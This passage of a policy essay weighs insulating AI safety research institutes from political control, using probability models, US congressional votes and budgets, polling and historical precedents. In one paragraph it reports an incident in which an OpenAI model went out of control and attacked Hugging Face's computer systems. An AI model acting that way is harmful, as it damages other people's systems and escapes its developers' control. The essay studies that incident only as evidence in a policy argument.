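P(broad | survival) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42 / 0.58 ≈ 0.72

If a second hostile government, deciding independently, also spared the programme, the observer's estimate would rise to about 0.82. If the law forbids cuts, the programme survives whether its support is broad or narrow, so the observer learns nothing from its survival and the estimate stays at 0.6.

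Now suppose that ministers cut programmes mainly because the other party started them, so that they cut a broadly supported programme with probability 0.5 and a narrowly supported one with probability 0.55. After a cut, the chance that support is broad falls only from 0.6 to 0.58, and after survival it rises only to 0.63. An observer learns almost nothing about support from either outcome, but a cut still closes the programme and its staff leave.

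A cut is therefore good evidence that support is narrow only if ministers are much more likely to make it in that case. Observers learn little from a cut if ministers wanted to save money across the board or were quarrelling with a company. It also has to be clear whether a cut happened. By the end of 2026 the American testing centre had kept its budget and much of its work, but "safety" had been removed from its name, and it had lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Observers could disagree about whether it had survived or been cut.

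Britain's institute survived a change of governing party, but that was a weak test of its support because Labour had not opposed it. The American centre's survival in 2025 is better evidence of broad support, since the new president had revoked the executive order behind it.

### A unanimous committee and a flat budget

Action in Congress seems to be more direct evidence of how broad the support is. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law. The committee recorded the vote as 29–0. In February, two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, had introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk reported that this bill would do the same, and that a Senate committee had approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024.

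The 29–0 vote is weaker evidence of broad support than it looks. The committee approved ten AI and data-centre bills that day, none with more than one vote against, so its votes did little to distinguish popular proposals from unpopular ones. Members also avoided the subjects most likely to divide them. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the Democrat Luz Rivas complained that the majority had threatened to withdraw the data-centre bill if she offered an amendment on how the centres affect nearby communities.

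Members also postponed a decision on funding. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew one that would have lifted a cap on hiring technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have backed the $100 million. Leaders of both parties therefore agreed that the centre needed more money, but did not yet want to ask the full House for it.

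Even if the bill passes, the centre may not get the $20 million, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend up to a set sum, and a separate appropriation must provide the money. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 appropriation set a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement ("no less than $55,000,000") but a maximum for the centre's share of it ("up to $10,000,000"). That fits strong support for technical standards and more cautious support for testing the most advanced models.

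Neither bill is known to have had a vote in its full chamber by the start of December 2026. Rep. Lofgren's office said in June that she hoped the House would vote on the committee's package before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Obernolte's earlier version passed the same committee on 11 September 2024, but Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) shows no action on it afterwards. In both 2024 and 2026, legislators supported the centre when they had to give up nothing to do so, but congressional leaders did not think it important enough for floor time.

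Obernolte has also tried to include the centre in a larger agreement. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft law that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The draft would also stop states from making their own laws on how companies develop the most advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If Congress rejected the draft, the vote might reflect opinions about states' rights more than about AI testing.

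### The 2027 budget

Budget votes are even harder to interpret, because the centre's money is a tiny part of a bill that also funds the FBI, NASA and the census. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the administration asked for $854 million for NIST in 2027 and House Republicans proposed about $1 billion. A House subcommittee passed the bill by 8 votes to 6, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, and the full Appropriations Committee approved it by 32 to 28 in May. Six weeks later, the House science committee was unanimous on the centre's charter.

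If this bill became law and the centre lost money, few people could conclude anything about AI safety research from the vote. The administration justified its cuts at NIST by accusing the agency of a "radical climate agenda". Both the House and the administration proposed to make much of the saving in construction, cutting spending there from $386 million to $88 million. This case resembles the second version of the example, in which a cut moves the estimate from 0.6 to 0.58.

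The Senate's version is more generous. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by its Republican majority, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the centre. The bill was still a draft in mid-November. Susan Collins, the committee's chair, had not said whether or when members would debate their 2027 bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

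Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and a stopgap has held most spending near 2026 levels, which gives the centre about $10 million a year. Legislators did not choose that figure for 2027, so it is weak evidence of whether support has grown or shrunk since January.

The 2026 budget is a better test. The administration asked to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 57%, but Congress, with Republicans in control of both chambers, gave it $8.8 billion, only slightly less than the year before. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* describes a compromise that leaders of both parties praised, for opposite reasons. Republican legislators rejecting a Republican president's cuts is better evidence of broad support than Democrats rejecting them. But these legislators were defending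 science in general, and AI safety research benefited along with everything else.

For 2027, both chambers of Congress also rejected the president's request for $1.2 billion for an Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Senators instead proposed up to about $468 million for the department's programme to speed up science with AI. That is more than 46 times the testing centre's budget, although hardly any legislator speaks against the centre.

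### What voters tell pollsters

Pollsters ask much more often about AI rules than about research budgets. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group focused on technology and national security, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if companies then developed AI more slowly, or let AI develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Keeping the rules won by 80% to 9%, with the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies.

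This is strong evidence that concern about AI safety is broad, because the question named a trade-off and a large majority in each party accepted it. It is weaker evidence about research funding, because a person can want strict rules and still think that companies should pay for the testing. The preference for independent experts is only weak evidence for insulation, since some respondents may have had private auditors or university scientists in mind.

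The parties differ mainly on trust. In another 2025 survey, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican was president at the time, and the gap would probably reverse under a Democrat. A poll asking whether "the Trump administration's" testing centre should get more money might therefore mostly measure opinions of Trump.

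Public opinion also reacts to policy. In "The Public as Thermostat" (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared American government spending with people's answers on whether the government spent too much or too little. When spending on defence or on a group of social programmes went up, fewer people wanted further increases, and when it went down, more did.

A hostile government may increase support for the programme it attacks. In November 2016, 43% of Americans had a favourable view of the 2010 health reform law, according to the health research organisation KFF. By August 2017, after Republicans had spent months trying to repeal it, 52% did. Anyone who took the repeal effort as proof that support was narrow would have lowered their estimate of that support while it was growing.

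Gallup asked its question after Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, so some of the 80% might be a reaction of this kind. But in a Pew survey from August 2024, when Biden was still president, 58% of people worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Majorities of both parties worried more that it would not go far enough (55% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats). Trump's policies therefore cannot explain most of the concern.

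Wlezien's thermostat model also applies only if people notice the policy. Few Americans know what the testing centre spends, so its flat budget has probably not made anyone demand more spending.

### What kills programmes

Political scientists disagree about how many public bodies survive, partly because they count differently. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 American government organisations it studied from 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis's much higher death rate, 62% of the agencies created since 1946, comes from a different sample and a different way of counting. On a strict count, the US AI Safety Institute ended in June 2025 after about 19 months, while on a loose count it still exists, three years old and under its third name.

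Lewis also found, with Daniel Carpenter, that an American agency's risk of closure rises in its early years and falls later. Three years of survival is therefore only modest evidence that either AI institute will last.

In "After Enactment" (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to shrink or disappear when the party balance in Congress had moved away from what it was when the programme began. Lewis found the same pattern for agencies.

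Control of Congress can change without any change in the number of people who want the programme. Supporters of the political test can reply that voters elected the new majority, but those voters may have chosen it because of prices or immigration, and a few seats can change which party is in control.

The closest American precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from the early 1970s. It cost roughly $20 million a year, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. Republicans won Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they ended the office's funding the next year, although a majority of the House had voted that summer to keep it. The office had many mild supporters but few who would fight for it, and cutting it let legislators show that they would cut Congress's own budget. In 2019 Congress's audit office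 set up a new team that does similar work.

The office's closure showed that its support was weak, but not necessarily narrow. A programme can have supporters in both parties and still lose to opponents who care more. AI safety research may be in this position, since 80% of the public supported it in a poll but congressional leaders face little pressure to hold a vote.

Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), explains why wide initial support is not enough to make a reform last. The Senate passed its version of the 1986 tax reform, which removed many special tax breaks, by 97 to 3, but later Congresses gradually put tax breaks back. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, lasted much better. Airlines reorganised their routes, new companies entered the market, and the agency that had set fares closed, so hardly anyone had both the wish and the means to restore the old system.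 Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts when it changes what organised groups want and leads them to invest in the new arrangement.

By that standard, government testing of AI models has better prospects than most AI safety research. Companies that build testing into their release schedules have a reason to keep it. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, the Associated Press reported. People harmed by biased hiring tools are not similarly organised, so research on their problem could disappear under either party without much resistance.

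### What survival selects for

Programmes that survive hostile governments tend to be those that can describe their work in words the new government likes. Supporters of the American centre have learned to do this. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), dated 21 April, 26 organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the centre. The signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Knowledge, the software company Workday and two universities, and are a much wider group than the research community that critics accuse of dominating the field. They justify the increase by citing American innovation, competitiveness and the administration's AI plan. The letter mentions risks and public trust, but the word "safety" appears only in the name of a signatory.

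Obernolte's bills changed in the same way. Tech Policy Press reported that the stated purpose of his 2024 version included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft of the new version, refers only to research, development and evaluation of AI systems.

Much of the substance survived the change in wording. The science committee added explainability and interpretability research to the 2026 bill by voice vote. It also added an instruction to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, which is close to what alarmed the directors of Britain's institute. Valerie Foushee's amendment on assessing AI risks to children was withdrawn, even though protecting children is a popular cause. So the committee's choices do not simply follow public opinion, and technical subjects that sound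 like security may win approval more easily than social ones.

This makes survival a poor measure of support for AI safety research as a whole. If a government keeps tests for biological weapons and drops tests for discrimination, an observer learns that the weapons tests have powerful supporters, but cannot tell whether the public wanted the discrimination tests, or whether their supporters were just less successful at presenting them as a national security matter.

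Sometimes work continues after legislators have voted to end it. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to find terrorists by searching huge amounts of personal data. Journalists later reported that parts of it had moved to an intelligence research office under new names. The vote was fairly good evidence of political opposition, but the programme's partial survival showed only that a secret budget had protected it. Support for AI work that moves into intelligence agencies could become equally hard to judge.

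### Accidents and elections

Support for testing may also depend more on what AI systems do than on who wins elections. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next day Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident showed how urgent the centre's mission was. He also repeated his estimate that the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year.

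But Obernolte had already proposed that sum in June, and both bills existed by then. The incident gave existing supporters a better argument, but there is little sign that it converted many opponents. By November, when the Associated Press described growing public anxiety about AI agents escaping control, the centre's annual allocation had not increased.

The White House changed its position more, and no election caused the change. It began by revoking Biden's AI order, but by June 2026 it was asking companies for early access to their models so that the government could examine them. In Britain, the extra £120 million for the institute came in October, after the summer's incidents, but earlier increases had come without any such prompt. The timing suggests that growing AI abilities and visible failures move governments of all kinds in the same direction, at least on security.

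If that is right, waiting for the next hostile government is a slow way to measure support, and it may give the wrong answer. If that government cut testing in a quiet year, support would look weak, even though the same government might expand testing after an accident.

### Cheaper ways to measure support

Legislators can test support without closing anything. The cheapest method is a poll, as long as the question includes the cost. Pollsters could ask random halves of a sample whether the government should spend $10 million or $100 million a year on testing AI models, and let everyone choose to spend the money on something else instead. They could also leave the president's name out of the question for half the sample to see how much party loyalty affects the answers. Polls would still not measure how much people care, which is where support for the Office of Technology Assessment was weak.

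A scheduled vote would measure that better, because legislators must use their time and go on record. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a programme with broad support fails a separate renewal vote with probability 0.2 and one with narrow support fails it with probability 0.7. If the chance of broad support is 0.6 before the vote, it falls to 0.3 after a failed vote and rises to 0.8 after a successful one. The vote therefore provides more information than the hostile government did in the first example.

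Section 702, a law that lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications, expires every few years unless Congress renews it. In April 2024 the House renewed it by 273 votes to 147. A proposal to require a warrant before officials searched the data for Americans' messages failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Both parties split, so the votes were much better evidence of opinion than a party-line budget vote is. The programme kept running while members argued.

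Fixed expiry dates often work less well. Congress gives hundreds of billions of dollars a year to programmes whose authorisations have lapsed, so members can avoid the vote without stopping the programme. They can also put the renewal in a larger bill. In 2019, Congress renewed the trust fund for PCORI, which funds medical research, as part of a large year-end spending package, so nobody can tell how many members would have supported PCORI on its own. A charter for an AI institute could require a separate recorded vote every five years and continue the previous year's budget for two more years if the vote failed or never took place. That would give staff time to find other work, or supporters time to win a second vote.

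Other funders' decisions are an ongoing test of support. Britain's Alignment Project has backers in several countries and sectors, and each decides for itself whether to renew. If a Canadian public body, a charity and a British research agency all left within a year, ministers should ask why. Their departure would be better evidence about the programme than one new minister's dislike of it, unless they left because of the same economic downturn or copied one another.

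Co-funders' support mainly reflects the opinion of specialists and donors, so a programme that experts love and voters would reject could keep all of its partners. The AI companies among them have their own reasons to stay, so support from a sponsor outside the industry, or from one that worries about different harms, is more informative. If a civil-rights foundation put its own money into a security institute's testing programme, that would give ministers better evidence of broad support than another gift from a company whose models the institute tests.

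## Weighing the two errors, decision by decision

Insulating a research programme from elected politicians makes it less likely that they will end good work, but more likely that the protected body running it will continue bad work. Whether insulation is worthwhile depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### A model of the two errors

Suppose a programme costs C. With probability p its priorities are sound and it is worth V; otherwise it is worth nothing. Politicians end a sound programme with probability a and an unsound one with probability b, in both cases after spending a share s of the cost. A protected programme always runs to the end.

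The two arrangements differ only when politicians would have ended the programme. Finishing a sound programme yields V − C, while stopping it partway loses sC, so stopping is worse by V − C + sC. Stopping an unsound programme saves the money not yet spent, which is (1 − s)C. Protection is therefore better when

p × a × (V − C + sC) > (1 − p) × b × (1 − s) × C

The left side is the expected loss when politicians end sound work, and the right side is the expected saving when they end unsound work.

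Suppose, with invented numbers, that V = 3C, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, so politicians are somewhat better than chance at picking out bad programmes. If they act before any money is spent (s = 0), protection is better when 0.8p is greater than 0.6(1 − p), which means p must be above about 0.43. If they act halfway through (s = 0.5), protection is better when p is greater than 0.3(1 − p), which means p must be above about 0.23.

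The second figure favours bad programmes less than it seems to. A protected programme that would be worth three times its cost if sound is worth starting only if p is above one third, so one with a 25% chance of being sound is not worth starting. But if politicians usually intervene halfway, every programme worth starting is also worth protecting.

If politicians intervene early instead (s = 0), a programme under their control is worth starting when p is above 0.25, because they will often stop the bad ones before they cost anything. Most model testing is close to this case, while alignment research is closer to the case in which politicians stop work halfway.

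The break-even also depends on how well politicians tell good work from bad. If they end both kinds equally often, the break-even at s = 0 is exactly one third, so political control is never better than protection for a programme that deserves funding. If they rarely end sound work, with a at 0.1 and b still at 0.6, the break-even rises to 0.75, and protection makes sense only for programmes that are fairly likely to be sound.

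Supporters of insulation can also shift the result by raising V. If preventing a catastrophe makes a sound programme worth ten times its cost, the break-even at s = 0 drops to about 0.14. Since nobody can measure that benefit, advocates could justify protecting almost any programme this way.

### Who recognises bad research first

The model so far understates the case for protection, because a protected body can cancel its own failures. If it ends unsound work with probability r, politicians raise that probability by only b − r, which replaces b in the formula. With r at 0.3, the break-even value of p falls from 0.43 to 0.27 for early intervention and from 0.23 to 0.13 for intervention halfway. If r is as high as b, protection is better at any value of p, because politicians would end no more unsound work than the body itself does.

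Experts also end good work by mistake, and if they do so with probability q, a − q replaces a. A captured body, whose staff favour their own community, might have q = 0.3 and r = 0.1. The break-even for intervention halfway is then 0.5, more than twice the earlier figure. The argument over insulation is therefore mostly about which side is better at telling sound research from unsound. A supporter and an opponent of insulation can agree about the costs and still disagree about r and b.

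We might expect experts to do better partly because they have more incentive to find out which action is right. Maskin and Tirole extended their model so that learning this took effort, and found that officials facing re-election were less likely to make that effort. Stephenson and Gersen (2023) describe a related problem, "over-accountability", in which rational but poorly informed voters reward a bad action over a good one, so elections make officials behave worse. For example, a minister might win praise for cancelling an obscure study that was about to succeed.

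But experts are poor at noticing a mistake that everyone in their field shares. American medical researchers were slow to include women in clinical trials, and auditors and legislators had to push them. So r is probably higher than b when an experiment is failing, and lower when a whole community has neglected a question. This is a reason to insulate some decisions and not others.

### The same trade-off in vetoes

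Gratton and Morelli (2021), in *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, study these two errors in ordinary lawmaking. In their model, one politician proposes a reform and another can veto it. A competent proposer's reform raises voters' welfare by A, and an incompetent proposer's reform lowers it by D. An incompetent proposer always proposes something, because proposing nothing would reveal the incompetence. A competent veto player can recognise a bad reform, while an incompetent one must guess and worries about looking foolish. The veto therefore stops some bad reforms and some good ones.

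They find that voters are always better off with the veto if a bad reform does at least as much harm as a good one does good. If the reform is ending a research programme, a good cut saves (1 − s)C and a bad one loses V − C + sC. In the example above, a bad cut loses twice as much as a good one saves if politicians act at the start, and five times as much if they act halfway, so a veto on cuts would always be worth having.

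This seems to contradict the break-even of 0.43, below which political control beat protection. But complete protection blocks every cut, whereas a competent veto player lets the good cuts through. That favours a rule under which a minister can end a programme only if somebody else agrees, such as a legislative committee with members from both main parties.

The result assumes that the veto player is as likely to be competent as the proposer. A captured body with a veto over its own closure would not meet that condition. Gratton and Morelli also warn that an overly cautious unelected veto player could block every reform it did not understand, with "potentially catastrophic consequences".

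They also find that vetoes are more attractive when voters are unlikely to learn in time whether a reform worked, as is usual in AI safety research, and less attractive in an emergency, when delay does more harm than a wrong decision. For example, a government that wanted testers to stop other work and examine a newly dangerous model would have good reason to resent a veto.

### What the model leaves out

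The model assumes that sound research is worth the same whoever controls it, but research has little value if nobody in government uses it. Suppose a £10 million programme has an even chance of being sound, and politicians would intervene halfway through if it were unprotected. On the earlier numbers, its expected gain is £5 million with protection and £1.5 million without. If independence led ministers to ignore the results, so that a sound programme was worth 23% less, the advantage of protection would disappear. Britain's prime minister quotes the national institute's warnings to Parliament, so the institute could lose a good deal of influence by becoming more independent of him.

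A minister who cannot drop one project may also retaliate by trying to close the whole body. In the same example, protection would still be better unless a government closed the body halfway through the programme more than 35% of the time. The American cases of 2025 make a rate that high less far-fetched for a body that has made powerful enemies.

*Executive Constraints as Robust Control* (Mueller, 2018) models governments whose policies are reviewed by imperfectly informed judges. In the model, limiting politicians' discretion reduces risk but can worsen their incentives. A minister who cannot alter a research programme has less reason to learn what it does or to defend it when money is short, so a and b may get worse under partial insulation.

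The formula also counts only results. Many people think a decision about public money is better if someone they elected made it, even when an expert would have chosen the same thing. The value of having elected officials decide is hard to express in pounds, but leaving it out favours insulation.

The model's most serious omission is that people may disagree about what counts as sound, and therefore about p. A government that thinks tests for discrimination are worthless will regard ending them as correcting an error, while its opponents will regard it as ending sound work, so both could use the formula correctly and get opposite answers. The model helps most with decisions where people of different politics would agree on whether the work had succeeded.

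### The total budget

The case for guaranteeing the budget is that losing a research team does more harm than the savings justify, and politicians often lose teams unintentionally by approving money late. The case for leaving the total to legislators is that someone has to compare AI safety research with hospitals, schools and lower taxes. AI experts know little about those alternatives and can always think of a use for more money.

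Letting politicians choose within a range can satisfy much of both arguments. Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians’ Hands*, asked what limits voters should impose if they do not fully know a politician's preferences or the circumstances she will face. The best rule in their model sets a floor and a cap and lets her choose freely between them.

For Britain's institute, Parliament might set a floor of £50 million a year and a cap of £130 million for five years. The floor would keep the core staff. The cap would stop a frightened government from tripling the budget after an accident, which could lead to the kind of boom and freeze that hurt American biomedical researchers. Parliament would have to be able to raise the cap by a vote.

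Britain has had some of this stability without a law. Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025. That would last roughly three and a half years at that rate. Since then, the prime minister and the responsible department have both changed, and the government has added money. But a future chancellor could take back whatever remains, and researchers deciding whether to join the institute have to consider that risk.

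### Broad priorities

The model is least useful for this decision, because people disagree about what counts as sound work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for protection against biological threats from AI and £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, which it linked to workers' concerns. Ranking the two is a value judgement, so politicians have the better claim to make it.

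The best argument for experts is that they may notice a new danger first. In a November 2026 letter quoted by The Straits Times, the British directors wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". If ministers had restricted the institute to a narrow list of subjects in 2023, it might not have been able to give that warning. A government could set the main subjects and still leave perhaps a tenth of the budget for research on dangers that the researchers select.

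Ministers may also be glad to leave an unpopular choice to scientists and blame them later, much as Alesina and Tabellini describe politicians using central banks as scapegoats. Publishing the aims with a minister's signature would make that harder.

### Individual awards

The case for political control is weakest here because a review panel has already screened the proposals. Suppose that 80% of the proposals the panel approves are sound, and that a political appointee then reviews the list. With V = 3C, rejecting a sound proposal loses 2C and rejecting an unsound one saves C. Since there are four sound proposals for each unsound one, the appointee does more good than harm only if they are more than eight times as likely to reject an unsound proposal as a sound one.

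For grants already halfway through, the appointee would need to be more than 20 times as likely to end an unsound project as a sound one. A specialist would find that hard, and an appointee reading applications from many fields has little chance of managing it. Rejecting a sound proposal before the grant begins does less harm if the money goes to the next proposal on the list, which may be nearly as good.

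Defenders of political control can reply that the 80% figure depends on an honest and varied panel. In a small field, reviewers may approve each other's weak proposals, and a minister will have to answer to Parliament for the waste. A minister may also know something that reviewers do not, such as a recipient's links to a foreign intelligence service. These are good reasons for rules on who may sit on a panel, and for a power to block awards on a few listed grounds with written reasons, but they do not justify letting a minister reorder the list.

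### Publication

Once researchers have finished a study, the government has spent nearly all the money, so s is close to 1, the right side of the inequality is close to zero, and blocking the report saves almost nothing. The remaining reason to block it is that publication might do harm.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports contain details that would help an attacker, and that publishing one of these does 10 units of harm, while publishing any other report does 1 unit of good. If ministers block 40% of the harmless reports and 60% of the dangerous ones, the public loses 36 units of benefit and avoids 60 units of harm, so the veto is justified. But if the researchers first remove the details from eight of the ten dangerous reports, the same veto prevents only 12 units of harm and loses about 39 units of benefit, so careful editing removes most of the case for a political veto.

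A government can routinely publish embarrassing findings about its own country's companies. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* contrasts the American AI centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes new cars into walls and shares the data publicly. That agency is part of a department whose head the president appoints, but buyers and manufacturers expect its results, so they would notice if one were suppressed. AI testing has no such routine, so whether an institute publishes its findings depends on the politician in charge. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the British letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it.

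The better argument for political control over publication is that the institute could lose access without it. AI companies share unreleased models voluntarily, and intelligence agencies share secrets with people they trust. Both may stop if scientists can publish whatever they like, and ministers may leave the institute out of sensitive discussions. A published rule about what testers must withhold, and for how long, would address much of this concern. A company could still refuse to take part if it expected a bad result, as it can now.

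### Three complete positions

People who argue about insulation usually defend a whole arrangement. Most of them are close to one of these:

| | Full independence | Ordinary ministerial control | Fixed-term mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | The body has its own income or a permanent guarantee | Ministers and legislators decide each year | Legislators set a sum or a range for several years |
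| Broad aims | The body decides | Ministers can change them at any time | Elected politicians set them for the same period |
| Individual awards | Experts decide | Ministers can overrule experts | Experts decide |
| Publication | Experts decide | Ministers can delay or stop a report | Experts decide, under published secrecy rules |
| How politicians correct a mistake | They change the law | They give an instruction | They wait for renewal, or get someone else's consent to an early change |

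**Full independence** almost removes the risk that politicians will end sound work, as long as the law survives, but it relies entirely on the body to find its own mistakes. That could be reasonable for a small foundation studying mathematics, where experts broadly agree about what a correct proof is. It is hard to defend for a body that chooses between protecting the public from epidemics and from discrimination, since voters can object to the choice only by getting the law changed.

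**Ordinary ministerial control** is quick, and it keeps researchers close to the people who can act on their findings. It can work very well when the head of government is interested in the subject, as in Britain, but its results depend heavily on who that person is. The American centre was also under ordinary political control, and officials could stop its reports without publishing an order.

**A fixed-term mandate** has a precedent in monetary policy. In 1991 Canada's government and central bank announced a joint inflation target, and the bank chose the interest rates to meet it. The Liberals won the 1993 election after criticising the bank for concentrating too narrowly on inflation. They extended the target but appointed a new governor when the old one's term ended. Later governments have renewed the target about every five years.

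Germany uses similar terms for research. Under the Pact for Research and Innovation, the federal government and the 16 states promised to raise funding for the largest public research organisations by 3% a year from 2021 to 2030. The organisations accept broad goals, report on them every year and choose their own projects. Coalitions of different parties have kept the arrangement since 2005.

The BBC's mandate does not fix its funding. Its royal charter, which runs from the start of 2017 to the end of 2027, sets its purposes, but ministers decide the licence fee separately. In January 2022 they froze the fee for two years, leaving the BBC with less money to carry out the same purposes.

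In Maskin and Tirole's framework, the drawbacks of changing officials favour longer mandates, while voters' dislike of being stuck with a bad official favours shorter ones. Alignment research takes years, which favours a longer mandate, but AI develops quickly, which favours a shorter one. Four or five years seems a sensible compromise, though testing could have a shorter mandate.

### Against a hostile government

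Suppose a government dislikes a programme so much that it has a 90% chance of ending it, whether or not the programme is sound. For the £10 million programme with an even chance of being sound, letting that government intervene halfway would turn an expected gain of £5 million into an expected loss of £4 million. A mandate that lasted until the work was finished would prevent this.

The arrangement would have had more mixed results in recent American history. If Congress had set a five-year mandate in 2023, the Commerce Secretary could not have rewritten the centre's mission by announcement in 2025, and the White House would have had to find a legal reason to stop the reports in 2026. But the mandate would not have protected Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as director after four days, because it would not cover who leads the body. A president who controls that post can appoint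 a director who picks friendly reviewers and publishes slowly, so the mandate would also need a fixed timetable for reports.

A hostile government could also write the mandate. If the Trump administration had fixed the centre's aims for five years in June 2025, they would have lasted until June 2030, about a year and a half into the next president's term. The mandate would have kept the programme narrower even if the next government wanted to widen it.

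Timing can reduce this problem. If a four-year mandate started halfway through each presidential term, a new president would follow the previous aims for two years before setting new ones. Congress often changes hands at the midterm elections, so both parties would often have to agree. Lau and colleagues report that from January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, so a mandate passed in 2027 would need Trump's signature as well as Democratic votes. If the two sides could not agree, the old terms would have to continue for a while. Otherwise, either side could close the programme by refusing to negotiate.

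Some politicians will refuse any such limit. Gratton and Morelli find that when voters seldom learn how reforms turned out, competent politicians want checks, because a veto player's approval shows that their proposals are good. Incompetent politicians prefer none. If this applies to research, the governments most likely to adopt a mandate are those that need it least.

### Against a captured expert body

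A mandate limits what a captured body can do, because politicians choose the main subjects, but experts can still interpret those subjects to suit themselves. A panel told to study cyberattacks might fund only its members' preferred methods and call the others weak. Safeguards in review can make this harder, and published findings give rejected researchers something to criticise.

If an insulated programme is captured anyway, politicians have to wait until its mandate ends to fix it. Suppose a quarter of a £66 million annual budget goes to poor work, and legislators find out at a random point in a five-year mandate. They would wait two and a half years on average, during which the programme would waste about £41 million. Under ordinary control, a minister who noticed the waste and had no personal ties to the people responsible could stop it at once.

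An early-change clause would shorten the wait by letting a minister propose new aims during the term. After an outside audit, a legislative committee from both main parties would have to approve them. Gratton and Morelli's model supports this kind of veto because it can let good changes through. The committee should not include anyone the body funds.

The clause would not help if ministers, legislators and experts all made the same mistake. For example, they might all prefer work on weapons and cyberattacks and neglect a danger none of them took seriously. Nobody would ask for an early change, and the same people would renew the same aims at the end of the term. Ordinary ministerial control would do no better, but a second funder with different opinions might.
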